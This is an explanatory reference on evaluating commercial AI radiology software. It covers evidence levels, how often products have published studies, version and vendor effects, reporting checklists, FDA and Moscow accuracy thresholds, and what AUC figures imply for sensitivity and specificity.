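A peer-reviewed study of imaging software may test whether the program gives the same answer twice or how many patients survive. In 1991, Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury published a scale that ranks medical imaging studies by the kind of benefit they measure. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale for AI software. The examples in the table are for a program that marks lung nodules on CT scans.

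| Level | What the study measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Whether the software works and could be useful | It gives nearly the same nodule volume on two scans taken minutes apart |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | The software's accuracy on its own | It marks 90% of the nodules that an expert panel found |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether clinicians' readings change | Radiologists find more nodules with it than without it |
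| 4. Treatment | Whether decisions about patients change | Doctors order fewer unnecessary follow-up scans |
| 5. Patient outcome | Illness, survival or quality of life | Fewer patients die of lung cancer |
| 6. Society | Costs set against benefits | The health service pays an acceptable price for each healthy year gained |

Standalone tests are level 2 evidence, and reader studies, which the FDA often expects for detection and diagnosis software, are level 3. Level 5 evidence is very rare, as the US count in the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows.

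The scale ranks studies by the type of question they address, not by how well the researchers answered it. A reader study with four radiologists and 50 scans is at level 3, while a careful standalone test on 100,000 scans is at level 2. Not every product needs to reach the top level. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that if software only makes a measurement that radiologists would otherwise make by hand, proof of accuracy may be enough, and further trials could mainly raise the price. The argument is weaker for software that flags suspected cancers for a radiologist to judge.

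### How many products have a published paper

The most detailed counts come from two reviews of CE-marked radiology products, both with the main title *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. In the first, which covered papers up to May 2020, van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of 100 products. The follow-up, by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), extended the count to 173 products from 90 companies.

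The second team started with the products listed in the Health AI Register, an online catalogue, on 31 March 2023, excluding heart ultrasound tools and suites that bundle many tasks. They searched PubMed, a public database of medical research, for the product and company names, and looked for more papers in the register and on company websites. They included original research in English that named the product or company in its methods or results, but excluded reviews, letters, study protocols and case reports. The PubMed search returned 2,398 papers, of which 274 were new and met the criteria. The register and websites supplied another 147. Adding the papers from the first review, except those on discontinued products, brought the total to 639.

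| | First review (to May 2020) | Second review (to March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products whose best evidence is at levels 1–2 | 18% | 35% |
| Products with evidence at levels 3–6 | 18% | 31% |
| Papers examined | 237 | 421 not in the first review |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with data from several hospitals | 30% | 41% |
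| Papers with data from several countries | 15% | 11% |
| Prospective studies | 19% | 16% |

Much of the rise from 36% to 66% comes from products getting older. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper went from 39% to 81% in less than three years, so only about half of the 88 newly listed products would have had one. Fewer new products were also arriving, with 44 entering the European market in 2020 and four in 2022. The criteria may also have loosened, since the first team accepted only papers that tested the software on data the developers had not used for training, and the second team's list of criteria doesn't include this condition.

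About 39% of the 173 products had only one to three papers, which is more than half of the products with any. Of the 421 newly counted papers, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy and about 24% reached level 3 or above. It is unclear whether the share at level 3 or above has grown, because the second team put the earlier share at 22% but the first review had reported 27%. Brain imaging had the most products, and most of these had no papers or only lower-level evidence. Chest imaging had the most products with evidence at level 3 or above.

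A more recent count for a single task gave a similar result. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, found 16 CE-marked products for lung nodules, six of which had no published papers. The other ten had 60 papers between them. Of these, 42 measured the software's accuracy on its own, 15 its effect on radiologists' readings and one its effect on treatment decisions. None reported patient outcomes or costs.

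### Older versions of the software

A paper on the right product may still cover a version that the company no longer sells. Makers of TB-reading software release new versions under the same brand name, and a new version can score the same X-ray quite differently.

Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran an older and a newer version of a product from the South Korean company Lunit on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. All of them had also had a genetic test of their sputum, which served as the reference standard and found TB in 280. The newer version had a slightly higher AUC, 0.78 against 0.76. But it also gave higher scores in general, with a median of 0.61 instead of 0.35. At the cut-off that suited the older version, 0.217, the results were:

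| Version and cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| Newer, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| Newer, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that upgraded the software but kept its old cut-off would have run 570 more sputum tests to find 17 more patients. After the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.480, the two versions performed about equally well. The study probably underestimates specificity in ordinary screening, because a radiologist had already called most of the participants' X-rays abnormal. The comparison between versions is more reliable because both read the same images.

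The AUC doesn't show whether a cut-off still works after a software update. If a new version raised every score by 0.2, the AUC would stay the same but every cut-off would mean something different. Researchers found a larger shift in CAD4TB, one of the first three products WHO evaluated. According to *CAD4TB software updates*, versions 5, 6 and 7 had AUCs of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80. At a cut-off of 40, however, version 6 detected 88.9% of patients with TB and version 7 detected 66.7%. A clinic that took this cut-off from a paper on version 6 and then installed version 7 would miss one in three patients with TB instead of one in nine.

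An old paper can also make a product look worse than it is. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) found that newer versions of CAD4TB and qXR did better than the versions WHO had assessed. If a rule requires a paper on the product but doesn't specify the version, the buyer has to work out whether the results still hold. Even the 2026 lung-nodule review counted papers on earlier versions as evidence.

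### Papers by the vendor

Many of the published studies had company employees as authors or received company funding. Both reviews of the European market classified a paper as independent only after checking its authors, funding and declared interests. The share of independent papers was 49% in the first review and 45% in the second, a small drop that could easily be chance. Of the 60 papers on lung nodules, 33 had some link to the vendor.

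A result linked to the vendor can still be correct, and the vendor often has the best access to the software and the most reason to pay for a test. But the vendor also chooses which patients to test, which cut-off to report and which competitor to compare itself with. The reviews measured how common vendor involvement was but did not compare vendors' results with independent results for the same product, so they cannot show how much that involvement inflates the scores.

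Independent tests of several products on the same images can show differences that a buyer might otherwise miss. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* reports a test of 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had TB. Two products had AUCs near 0.9, and three fell below 0.8. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* describes another team's test of 12 products in Vietnam, mostly on older people, which found AUCs from 0.82 down to 0.5, the level of chance. All of these products were on sale. A buyer could not have ranked them from separate company papers, each with its own patients and reference standard.

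Such comparisons remain scarce outside TB. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* lists 21 products, only seven of which had independent, peer-reviewed papers. One company, Gleamer, accounted for eight of the 18 papers.

### Different patients

Even an independent paper on the current version may describe patients unlike the buyer's. In the lung-nodule review by Antonissen and colleagues, only 24 of the 60 papers used scans from lung cancer screening, while 42 used scans from routine care, where patients often have symptoms or other illnesses and the nodules may be larger or more numerous. Germany already requires computer-assisted detection for every screening scan, so hospitals there need to know how the software performs on mostly healthy smokers and former smokers.

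In the Vietnamese study by Codlin and colleagues, the older Lunit version had an AUC of 0.81 in people who had never had TB and 0.67 in those who had. Healed TB leaves scars that can look like active disease. More than a third of the sample had a history of TB, so the overall AUC of 0.76 would not apply to a programme with few such patients or many more. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, which covers South Africa and Lesotho, also reports that accuracy was lower in older people and those with past TB, and that it differed between X-ray machines.

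Accuracy can vary widely between studies, even for one brand. Lunit's software had an AUC of nearly 0.9 in the South African comparison but 0.76 to 0.78 in Ho Chi Minh City. The software versions and patient selection differed, so the figures don't prove that the software works less well in Vietnam. But a buyer there who relied on the South African result could be badly misled.

Official documents may not help the buyer spot a mismatch. In Japan, researchers read the package inserts of 20 approved AI products for radiology and found that none gave complete information on the test patients (*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*).

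### Results that never appear

A company can meet the requirement by running three studies and publishing only the best one. Nobody knows how often this happens with imaging AI, because unpublished studies are hard to trace, and none of the reviews above documents a case. Antonissen and colleagues point out that companies also do not have to publish the results of the monitoring that European rules require.

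In other branches of medicine, researchers limit the problem by registering a study in a public database before it starts, so that others can later ask what became of it. Imaging AI researchers rarely do so. Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025), in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, reviewed 325 peer-reviewed papers and found a registration number in 2.8% of them. Only 4% explained how the researchers had chosen the sample size. Without a planned sample size, a team can stop collecting cases when the results look good, and readers can't tell. Most of these papers describe experimental models, not products on sale.

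Journals could also accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Only 8% of the editors in the peer review survey said their journal offered this.

The market reviews have a related weakness. Both teams took some of their papers from company websites, and companies have little reason to list studies in which their products did badly. Papers by outside researchers partly make up for this, since a team that tests 12 products at once can publish the failures along with the successes.

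### Reporting checklists

Journals and researchers have drawn up checklists of what authors should disclose so that readers can judge a study. The main one for this field is the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated with a panel of doctors, AI scientists, editors and statisticians. Authors mark each of its 44 items "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and are encouraged to give a page number for every "yes" and a reason for the other answers. The items include where the images came from, how the authors set the reference standard, how they dealt with missing data, whether they tested on external data, which cases the software got wrong, and who paid for the study.

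STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies more generally. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) was written after consultation with more than 240 people and adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. Several of the 40 items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* address the problems above. Under these items, authors should give the software's version number, say whether the test data match the intended patients, declare commercial interests and provide any registration number.

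Papers follow CLAIM unevenly. The 325 tumour-imaging papers met on average 55% of an expanded version, although scores improved over the years. Nearly all had an adequate title and abstract, but only 8% explained how they handled missing data. Two reviews from 2026 found higher averages. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found an average of 71% across 34 imaging studies, only 11 of which had tested on external data. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, on infections around dental implants, found an average of 73%, but none of its studies had tested on external data or reported registration. According to *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, only 7 of 117 papers on radiomics, the extraction of large sets of numerical features from images, mentioned using a checklist.

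A study can comply closely with CLAIM and still provide weak evidence. A maker could report openly that its own staff tested an old version on patients from one hospital, and earn full marks for those items. Tejani and colleagues note that CLAIM was never meant to be a scoring system. A buyer will learn more from the items that matter for its own decision than from a total score.

### The case for requiring a paper

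Despite these gaps, a paper often gives the buyer information unavailable elsewhere. Antonissen and colleagues describe published papers as often the only way to judge the efficacy of products with a European certificate. Even a vendor's own paper normally reports the hospitals, the number of patients and the reference standard, so a radiologist can see whether the study resembles local practice. Other researchers can also respond to it. Buyers know about the shifting cut-offs in TB software because independent teams tested successive versions and published the results.

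The requirement also costs the buyer little. The maker or a university pays for the study, journals organise the review, and the buyer only needs someone to read the result. The burden falls more on makers, especially new companies. In March 2023, requiring one paper of any kind would have excluded 34% of the 173 European products, and requiring evidence at level 3 or above would have excluded 69%.

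Counting papers is a poor way to judge products that detect many conditions. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists three publications for Annalise Enterprise CXR, which looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. A hospital that wants it mainly to detect collapsed lungs would need to know whether any of the three covers that finding.

A buyer can fix some of these weaknesses in the wording of the rule. It can ask for a paper on the version it would install, or a written account of what has changed since the version studied, and for at least one study done without the maker's money or staff. It can also ask the maker to list every study it has completed, published or not. However, fewer products qualify with each added condition. Of the 16 lung-nodule products, ten had a paper of any kind and eight had evidence at level 3 or above. For some of the ten, the only papers may concern an earlier version.

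## Minimum accuracy thresholds such as an AUC of 0.8

If a buyer asks only for a published study, a paper reporting an AUC of 0.6 would satisfy the rule, so some regulators and buyers also set a minimum score, or accuracy floor. It can apply to the AUC, to sensitivity and specificity at the working cut-off, or to the share of scans the software gets right. A minimum AUC of 0.8 still allows many errors, and the same product can meet it on one set of scans and fall below it on another.

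### Performance goals in US clearances

The FDA's special controls set no minimum score, but some makers set a performance goal for their product before the test and report in the public summary whether the software reached it. For triage software, the goal seems to depend on the product code, a three-letter label for a type of device. Image triage products appear under two codes, QAS and QFM. The FDA defines QFM as software that prioritises scans with suspected lesions. One product can carry both codes. For example, Annalise Enterprise checks chest X-rays for five conditions, with free air in the abdomen under QAS and the other four, including collapsed lung, under QFM.

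Under QFM, the recurring goal is an AUC above 0.95. Aidoc used it for a version of BriefCase that flags CT scans showing three or more fresh rib fractures. According to the FDA's published summary, the company tested the software on 308 scans from five US sites and measured an AUC of 0.972, with a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 95.1%. The same goal appears in Innolitics' accounts of Radify Triage, which reads chest X-rays, and of a recent mammogram triage product, which reached an AUC of 0.963.

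Innolitics describes the 0.95 figure as a requirement of the special controls for QFM products. The regulation contains no such number, so 0.95 is more likely a convention that reviewers and makers follow, and it may not always have been strict. The FDA cleared uAI Easy Triage-Rib, which looks for the same rib fractures as Aidoc's program, in January 2021 with an AUC of 0.93, according to a table in *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*.

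Under QAS, makers have used a goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity but have applied it differently. For one BriefCase product, which the FDA (2025) cleared in May 2025, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to reach 80%, according to Innolitics. In a 2026 summary for another BriefCase product, which flags blocked blood vessels in the brain, Aidoc counted the goal as met with a sensitivity of 81.4% and a specificity of 85.5%. The lower ends of those intervals were 71.6% and 78%, according to the FDA document, so the product would have failed the stricter standard. The looser standard may have been acceptable because the test only extended an already cleared program to another type of scan.

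The AUC goal can be much lower when the task is harder. Allix5 estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Innolitics reports that the maker had to show only that the lower end of the confidence interval for the AUC was at least 0.64, and measured an AUC of 0.70. That score would be poor for a program that detects tumours that are already visible.

A high AUC does not guarantee that triage software saves time. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), whose code is on a site of the FDA's imaging research division, models the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The expected time saving depends on the software's cut-off, how common the disease is and how busy the department is. Typical software, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, helps most in a busy clinic with too few staff.

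### The Moscow programme

Moscow's health department requires an AUC of at least about 0.8 and has published results for both the products that passed and those that failed. Its Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine runs the programme. The city's state clinics and hospitals send their images to a shared archive, the Unified Radiological Information Service, so the Center can connect a product to hundreds of scanners and collect the results in one place.

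#### Admission

*Experience in testing and comparing different solutions based on artificial intelligence* (Morozov, Sergunova and colleagues, 2019) sets out the Center's first admission rule. A product qualified if it had FDA approval or a CE certificate. Otherwise, it needed working installations in medical centres and original research articles in journals ranked Q1 or Q2, the upper half of their field by citations. Every product also had to connect to the hospital's image archive.

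The Center identified 27 companies. Fourteen agreed to answer its questionnaire, and ten went forward in two groups of five. The two ways to qualify were not equivalent, because a company with a CE certificate didn't need a paper, and the reviews of the European market found that many certified products had none.

In 2020 the city began a much larger trial, covering chest CT, chest X-rays and mammograms. *A methodology for selection and quality control of the radiological computer vision* (Andreychenko, Logunova and colleagues, 2022) lists different conditions for this trial and does not mention certificates or ranked journals. The Center invited commercial developers whose software had a stated radiological use, and left out those that did not reply within a month, had no computers of their own to process the images, or could not legally work in Russia. By this stage the Center was relying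 mainly on its own tests.

#### From the self-test to the calibration test

In an initial self-test, developers checked on their own premises, unsupervised, that their software could open and process a small set of sample files from the city's scanners.

The next step was a functional test on five examinations: two with the disease, two without it and one with a defect, such as a chest scan that did not cover the whole lung. Radiologists and engineers checked whether the software sorted the reading list, marked findings clearly and produced a usable report. Radiologists caught mistakes that engineers might have missed, such as one program marking bowel contents as a lung abnormality and another marking an area outside the chest.

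The third test, which the Center calls calibration, measured accuracy on 100 examinations from the city's archive, half of them with the target disease. Two radiologists labelled each examination, a third settled disagreements, and medical records or follow-up scans helped confirm the labels. The Center then calculated the AUC and chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This index gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. The Center chose the cut-off on the same 100 examinations it used to measure accuracy, so the resulting sensitivity and specificity are probably slightly too high.

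| AUC in the calibration test | Decision |
|---|---|
| Above 0.81 | The software goes on to real patients' images |
| 0.61 to 0.8 | The developer may revise it and try again |
| Below 0.6 | Unsuitable |

Of 40 products from 21 developers, 15 passed. The Center could not confirm the developers' accuracy claims for more than half of the products. Later papers from the Center give the pass mark as either 0.80 or 0.81.

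#### Monitoring and exclusion

Products that passed then had to work on the city's own scanners. Engineers ran two examinations from each of 295 machines, and the software could not handle images from 11% of the CT scanners, 29% of the X-ray units and 32% of the mammography units. These failure rates do not measure how well the software recognises disease, but a hospital with an incompatible scanner gets no result.

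Once a program was running, the Center checked it monthly for technical defects, such as examinations that came back late or not at all. If defects exceeded 10%, the Center checked weekly until the rate fell, and disconnected the program if the defects persisted. Radiologists could also mark each result as right or wrong, and experts reviewed a sample of the disagreements. After three months of use on new patients, developers received a state grant for each examination analysed, so a developer whose product failed also lost income.

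*Methodology for testing and monitoring artificial intelligence-based software for medical diagnostics* (Vasiliev, Vlazimirsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a seven-stage cycle that ends with the developer's revisions. A product that has changed significantly goes back to the calibration test.

#### One product, seven tests

Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues followed one program, Third Opinion Mammograms, through this cycle in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*. By then, to pass, software needed both an AUC and an accuracy (the share of examinations it classifies correctly) above 0.80 and within 10% of the developer's claims. The calibration set contained 100 women, half of them with cancer.

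| Test | Claimed AUC | Measured AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The program's AUC was high enough to pass the first test, but the program failed because at the chosen cut-off it raised a false alarm for 30% of the women without cancer, which lowered its accuracy to 0.77. The measured AUC was below the developer's claim in all seven tests, usually only slightly. The third test counted as a pass even though specificity was 11% below the claim, so the 10% rule evidently did not apply to every measure.

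The developer improved the software considerably, and the last AUC is well above the minimum. But a developer that is allowed to keep trying has more chances to pass by luck. The accuracy of 0.81 in the third test has a confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.89, so the true figure could easily have been below 0.80.

To enter the city's compulsory health insurance programme, a product also needed a technical defect rate below 10% and a score above 80% from an expert who reviewed samples of its results. Defects exceeded the limit in only one of 25 months. The expert's score averaged 72% over the monitoring period and rose from 54% to 80%. It is unclear whether the program met the expert-score requirement when it entered, because Vasilev and colleagues date its entry to June 2023, six months after testing began, but also report more than two years of monitoring as an earlier stage. Four of the paper's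 authors work for the developer, though they took no part in the analysis.

#### Three mammography products in routine use

Vasilev, Mayorova and colleagues, in *Comparison of artificial intelligence (AI) services for Breast Imaging-Reporting and Data System*, compared Celsus, Trio DM and Third Opinion, three products that had passed the calibration test. They anonymised the products in the results as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3. Between July and October 2023 the products analysed more than 81,000 routine screening mammograms. They were compared using BI-RADS, a standard scale on which categories 4 and 5 mean that the woman should have a biopsy.

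| | AI-1 | AI-2 | AI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC claimed by the developer | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy claimed by the developer | 91% | 83% | 91% |
| Accuracy on the Center's test set | 80.4% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy in routine screening | 92.9% | 77.0% | 83.5% |

With the line drawn between categories 3 and 4, only AI-3 exceeded 81% on the test set. All three had claimed more.

The routine accuracy figures overstate how well the programs perform. Radiologists put only about 2% of these mammograms in category 4 or 5, so a program that declared every woman healthy would have been right about 98% of the time, more often than any of the three programs. Accuracy is a reasonable measure on the Center's test set, where half the women have cancer, but a minimum accuracy requirement means very little in screening. The routine figures also compare the programs with the radiologists' opinion,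 not with biopsies.

The paper's sensitivity and specificity for routine use seem to be swapped. Its positive predictive value of about 99% is implausible when so few women have a suspicious mammogram, but would make sense if the calculation treated a normal mammogram as the positive result. If so, the three products flagged 63%, 78% and 68% of the mammograms that radiologists considered suspicious.

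#### The programme in 2026

The programme now offers radiologists more than 60 AI services, which have processed nearly 18 million examinations, according to HealthManagement (2026). The Center also publishes a "maturity matrix" that ranks products by AUC and rate of technical defects. Since May 2024, software has sorted chest X-rays in the city's clinics without a radiologist. If it classifies an X-ray as normal, the report goes straight into the patient's record.

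The article, which presents the programme's own point of view, reports that close to 100% of these normal results are correct. As with mammograms, that figure depends on how many patients are ill. If 2% have a serious finding, 98% of normal results would be correct even if the software sorted the X-rays at random. The article doesn't give the share of ill patients whose X-rays the software reports as normal, which would be much more informative.

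### What an AUC of 0.8 means for patients

The AUC measures how often the software scores a diseased patient higher than a healthy one, but clinics do not receive patients in such pairs. A buyer therefore needs to know what an AUC of 0.8 implies for sensitivity and specificity. The AUC alone does not determine them, but a simple model gives a good estimate.

Suppose that the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve, and that the scores of diseased patients follow a bell curve of the same width, shifted to the right by d standard deviations. If we draw one patient from each group, the difference between their scores has an average of d. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores, 1 and 1, add up to 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

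AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an AUC of 0.8, d/√2 must be 0.84, so d is 1.19.

A specificity of 90% requires a cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the healthy average, since 90% of a bell curve lies below that point. The diseased average is only 1.19 standard deviations above the healthy average, slightly below the cut-off, so the software catches just 46% of diseased patients. Because the two curves are mirror images, moving the cut-off to catch 90% of diseased patients lowers specificity to 46%.

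Consider 1,000 women at a breast screening clinic, six of whom have cancer. At a sensitivity of 90%, the software finds 5.4 of the six on average, whatever its AUC. The number of false alarms varies greatly:

| AUC | Specificity at 90% sensitivity | False alarms per 1,000 women | Share of flagged women who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46% | 533 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 296 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 147 | 3.5% |

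Software with an AUC of 0.8 would flag more than half of all the women screened. The British health service considers a false positive rate of 3% to 9% acceptable in breast screening, according to *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022). Under the model, the software would find 44% of cancers at a false positive rate of 9% and 24% at a rate of 3%.

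Real scores do not follow the model exactly. The newer version of Lunit's TB software had an AUC of 0.78 in Ho Chi Minh City. At the sensitivity of 90.4% that the researchers chose, the model predicts a specificity of 42%, close to the 43% they measured. The model is much less accurate for Aidoc's rib fracture program, which had an AUC of 0.972. At a specificity of 95%, the model predicts a sensitivity of 85%, but Aidoc measured 95%. The model can give a buyer a rough sense of what an AUC means, but it can't replace measurements at the cut-off.

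The model can also be used to compare minimum thresholds that use different measures. The table below includes two from outside the programmes described so far. WHO's target for a TB triage test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic device the FDA authorised, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In its main trial, it had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*.

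| Floor | What the software must reach | Equivalent AUC in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Allix5, breast cancer risk | AUC of 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Moscow calibration test | AUC of 0.80 or 0.81 | 0.80 or 0.81 |
| US triage software, code QAS | 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 0.88 |
| WHO target for TB triage | 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity | 0.90 |
| IDx-DR trial | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | 0.92 |
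| US triage software, code QFM | AUC of 0.95 | 0.95 |

How strict a threshold of 0.8 is depends on the measure. Requiring both sensitivity and specificity of 80% is considerably stricter than requiring an AUC of 0.8.

### Equal AUCs, different software

Two products can have the same AUC and suit quite different purposes. Suppose the ROC curve of program A rises in a straight line to a sensitivity of 65% at a specificity of 95%, then runs straight to the top right corner. The curve of program B has the same two-line shape but bends at a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65%. The area under such a curve is the average of the sensitivity and specificity at the bend, so both programs have an AUC of exactly 0.80, and their curves cross.

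| | Sensitivity at 90% specificity | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 67% | 27% |
| Program B | 27% | 67% |

A minimum AUC of 0.8 does not distinguish between the two programs. Program A would suit a clinic that can recall only a few patients and wants most recalls to be justified, while Program B would be better at identifying patients who are almost certainly healthy.

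Test results published by the FDA (2025) for Annalise Enterprise show a smaller difference of this kind. The software had a slightly higher AUC for free air in the abdomen (0.987) than for collapsed lung (0.984). But at a specificity of about 96%, it detected 91.4% of the patients with free air and 93.1% of those with a collapsed lung. Although the difference in detection rates is small enough to be chance, a hospital could not have predicted from the AUCs which condition the software would detect more often.

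In *Clinical and technical evidence*, part of its 2021 briefing on AI for mammograms, England's NICE called the AUC "not clinically meaningful" and said that it depends on the thresholds used in practice. The second claim is not quite right, because the AUC does not change when a clinic picks a different cut-off. NICE's objection still holds in another form, because a clinic flags patients at one particular cut-off, and much of the area under the curve comes from cut-offs that no clinic would use. In the example of 1,000 women, a screening programme would never choose a setting that flags 700 of them, yet the software's performance at that setting counts towards its AUC.

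The main argument for the AUC is that it lets a buyer compare products before anyone has chosen a cut-off. If one company reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and another reports 85% and 87%, it isn't obvious which product is better, because the companies may have set their cut-offs differently. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, or on how common the disease is, as long as the groups with and without the disease each contain the same kinds of patients. Moscow can therefore test on a set where half the women have cancer and get an AUC that is relevant to screening, whereas accuracy on that set would not be.

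This makes the AUC useful for rejecting weak products early, particularly when the buyer plans to set the cut-off itself, as the Moscow Center does. It is much less useful for deciding whether a product is good enough to use. A buyer can get the benefit of both measures by asking for sensitivity and specificity at several cut-offs. Annalise-AI reported them at three to five cut-offs for each condition. For collapsed lung, the results range from 97.1% sensitivity and 88.2% specificity to 90.7% sensitivity and 96.7% specificity.

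### How the choice of cases changes the score

An AUC depends on the test set as well as the software. Large, obvious tumours are easy to separate from normal tissue, so a test set with many of them produces a high AUC. The example of 20 scans at the start of this reference had an AUC of 0.86. The software had trouble recognising two of the diseased scans, which scored 45 and 30. If the researchers had left them out, the remaining eight diseased scans would have scored higher than the healthy scans in 76 of 80 pairs. The AUC would then have been 0.95, the level that US triage products aim for, with no change to the software.

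The same thing can happen unintentionally. Researchers who collect cancers from old reports will mostly find those that a radiologist noticed at the time, which tend to be easier to detect. They may also exclude blurred images, as Aidoc did with scans it considered technically inadequate in the rib fracture test. If the healthy scans come from young patients without other illnesses, the software has little to confuse with disease.

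The studies that NICE reviewed give an idea of how far the score can move. They include three AUCs for Transpara, a program that reads mammograms:

| Test set | Version | Transpara's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 outpatients of Japanese origin, 69 with cancer | 1.3.0 | 0.706 | 0.816 |
| 2,654 examinations from seven countries, 653 with cancer | 1.4.0 | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| 240 examinations from the US and Europe, 100 with cancer | 1.3.0 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

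Version 1.3.0 would have failed a minimum AUC of 0.8 in one study and passed it easily in another. In all three studies, the share of women with cancer was far higher than in screening, which NICE considered a significant limitation. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening programmes, asks for test sets without added cancers.

Qualified radiologists can score below 0.8 on difficult cases. In a reader study that Innolitics summarises, 23 US breast radiologists read 240 mammograms and averaged an AUC of 0.797 without software, so a strict minimum of 0.8 on those cases would have excluded the average radiologist. Their average rose to 0.871 with the software, and the software alone reached 0.883.

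The reference standard can affect measured accuracy as much as the patients do. *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* reports on TB software in a community screening project. Judged against radiologists' readings, the software had an AUC of 0.93 and a specificity of 84% at 90% sensitivity, well above WHO's target, but its specificity at the same sensitivity fell to 62%, below the target, when the reference was laboratory tests for the bacteria. The software had learned to detect roughly what radiologists detect, and some people with TB bacteria have X-rays that both classify as normal or ambiguous.

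How strict a minimum AUC is depends on the test cases. Moscow tests all products for a given task on its own images, so developers cannot choose an easy set. A buyer who accepts an AUC of 0.8 from any published paper lets whoever wrote the paper choose the test cases.

### Alternatives to an AUC floor

The most direct alternative to a minimum AUC is to set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, as the makers of IDx-DR did. These values describe performance at the cut-off the clinic will use, so the buyer can weigh missed disease against false alarms. But someone has to decide how to weigh them, and a single pair of values will not suit every clinic. A cut-off chosen to meet the minimums on the test set could also miss them at another hospital if the software's scores run higher or lower there.

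A buyer can instead set the number of patients it can recall and compare how many cancers each product finds within that limit. One of the Transpara studies in the NICE briefing did this with 2,683 mammograms of women with confirmed cancer. The researchers used a separate set of screening mammograms to find the cut-offs at which the software would recall 50%, 10% or 4% of women. At those cut-offs, it caught 99.3%, 87.7% and 76.1% of the cancers. British screening typically recalls about 4% of women, so the last figure is the most relevant to a British programme. The study was a conference abstract without peer review, and two of its authors had ties to the company.

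The partial AUC is a compromise that counts only the part of the curve a clinic might use, such as specificities above 90%. In that range, program A in the example above has an average sensitivity of 49% and program B 14%, although their full AUCs are equal. Innolitics reports that the maker of MammoScreen, another mammogram program, used a partial AUC in its FDA submission to measure how well readers found individual lesions. The buyer still has to choose the range, and figures for different ranges cannot be compared.

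Other tests compare the software with people or an earlier product instead of using a fixed number. In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the software may be, then check whether the data rule out a larger shortfall. According to Innolitics, the maker of Saige-Dx, which marks and rates suspicious areas on mammograms, used this approach for AUC, sensitivity and specificity in the submission that the FDA (2026) cleared in June 2026. Innolitics also reports that cmTriage, an older mammogram triage program, had to show a specificity comparable to the median for US screening radiologists in a national dataset.

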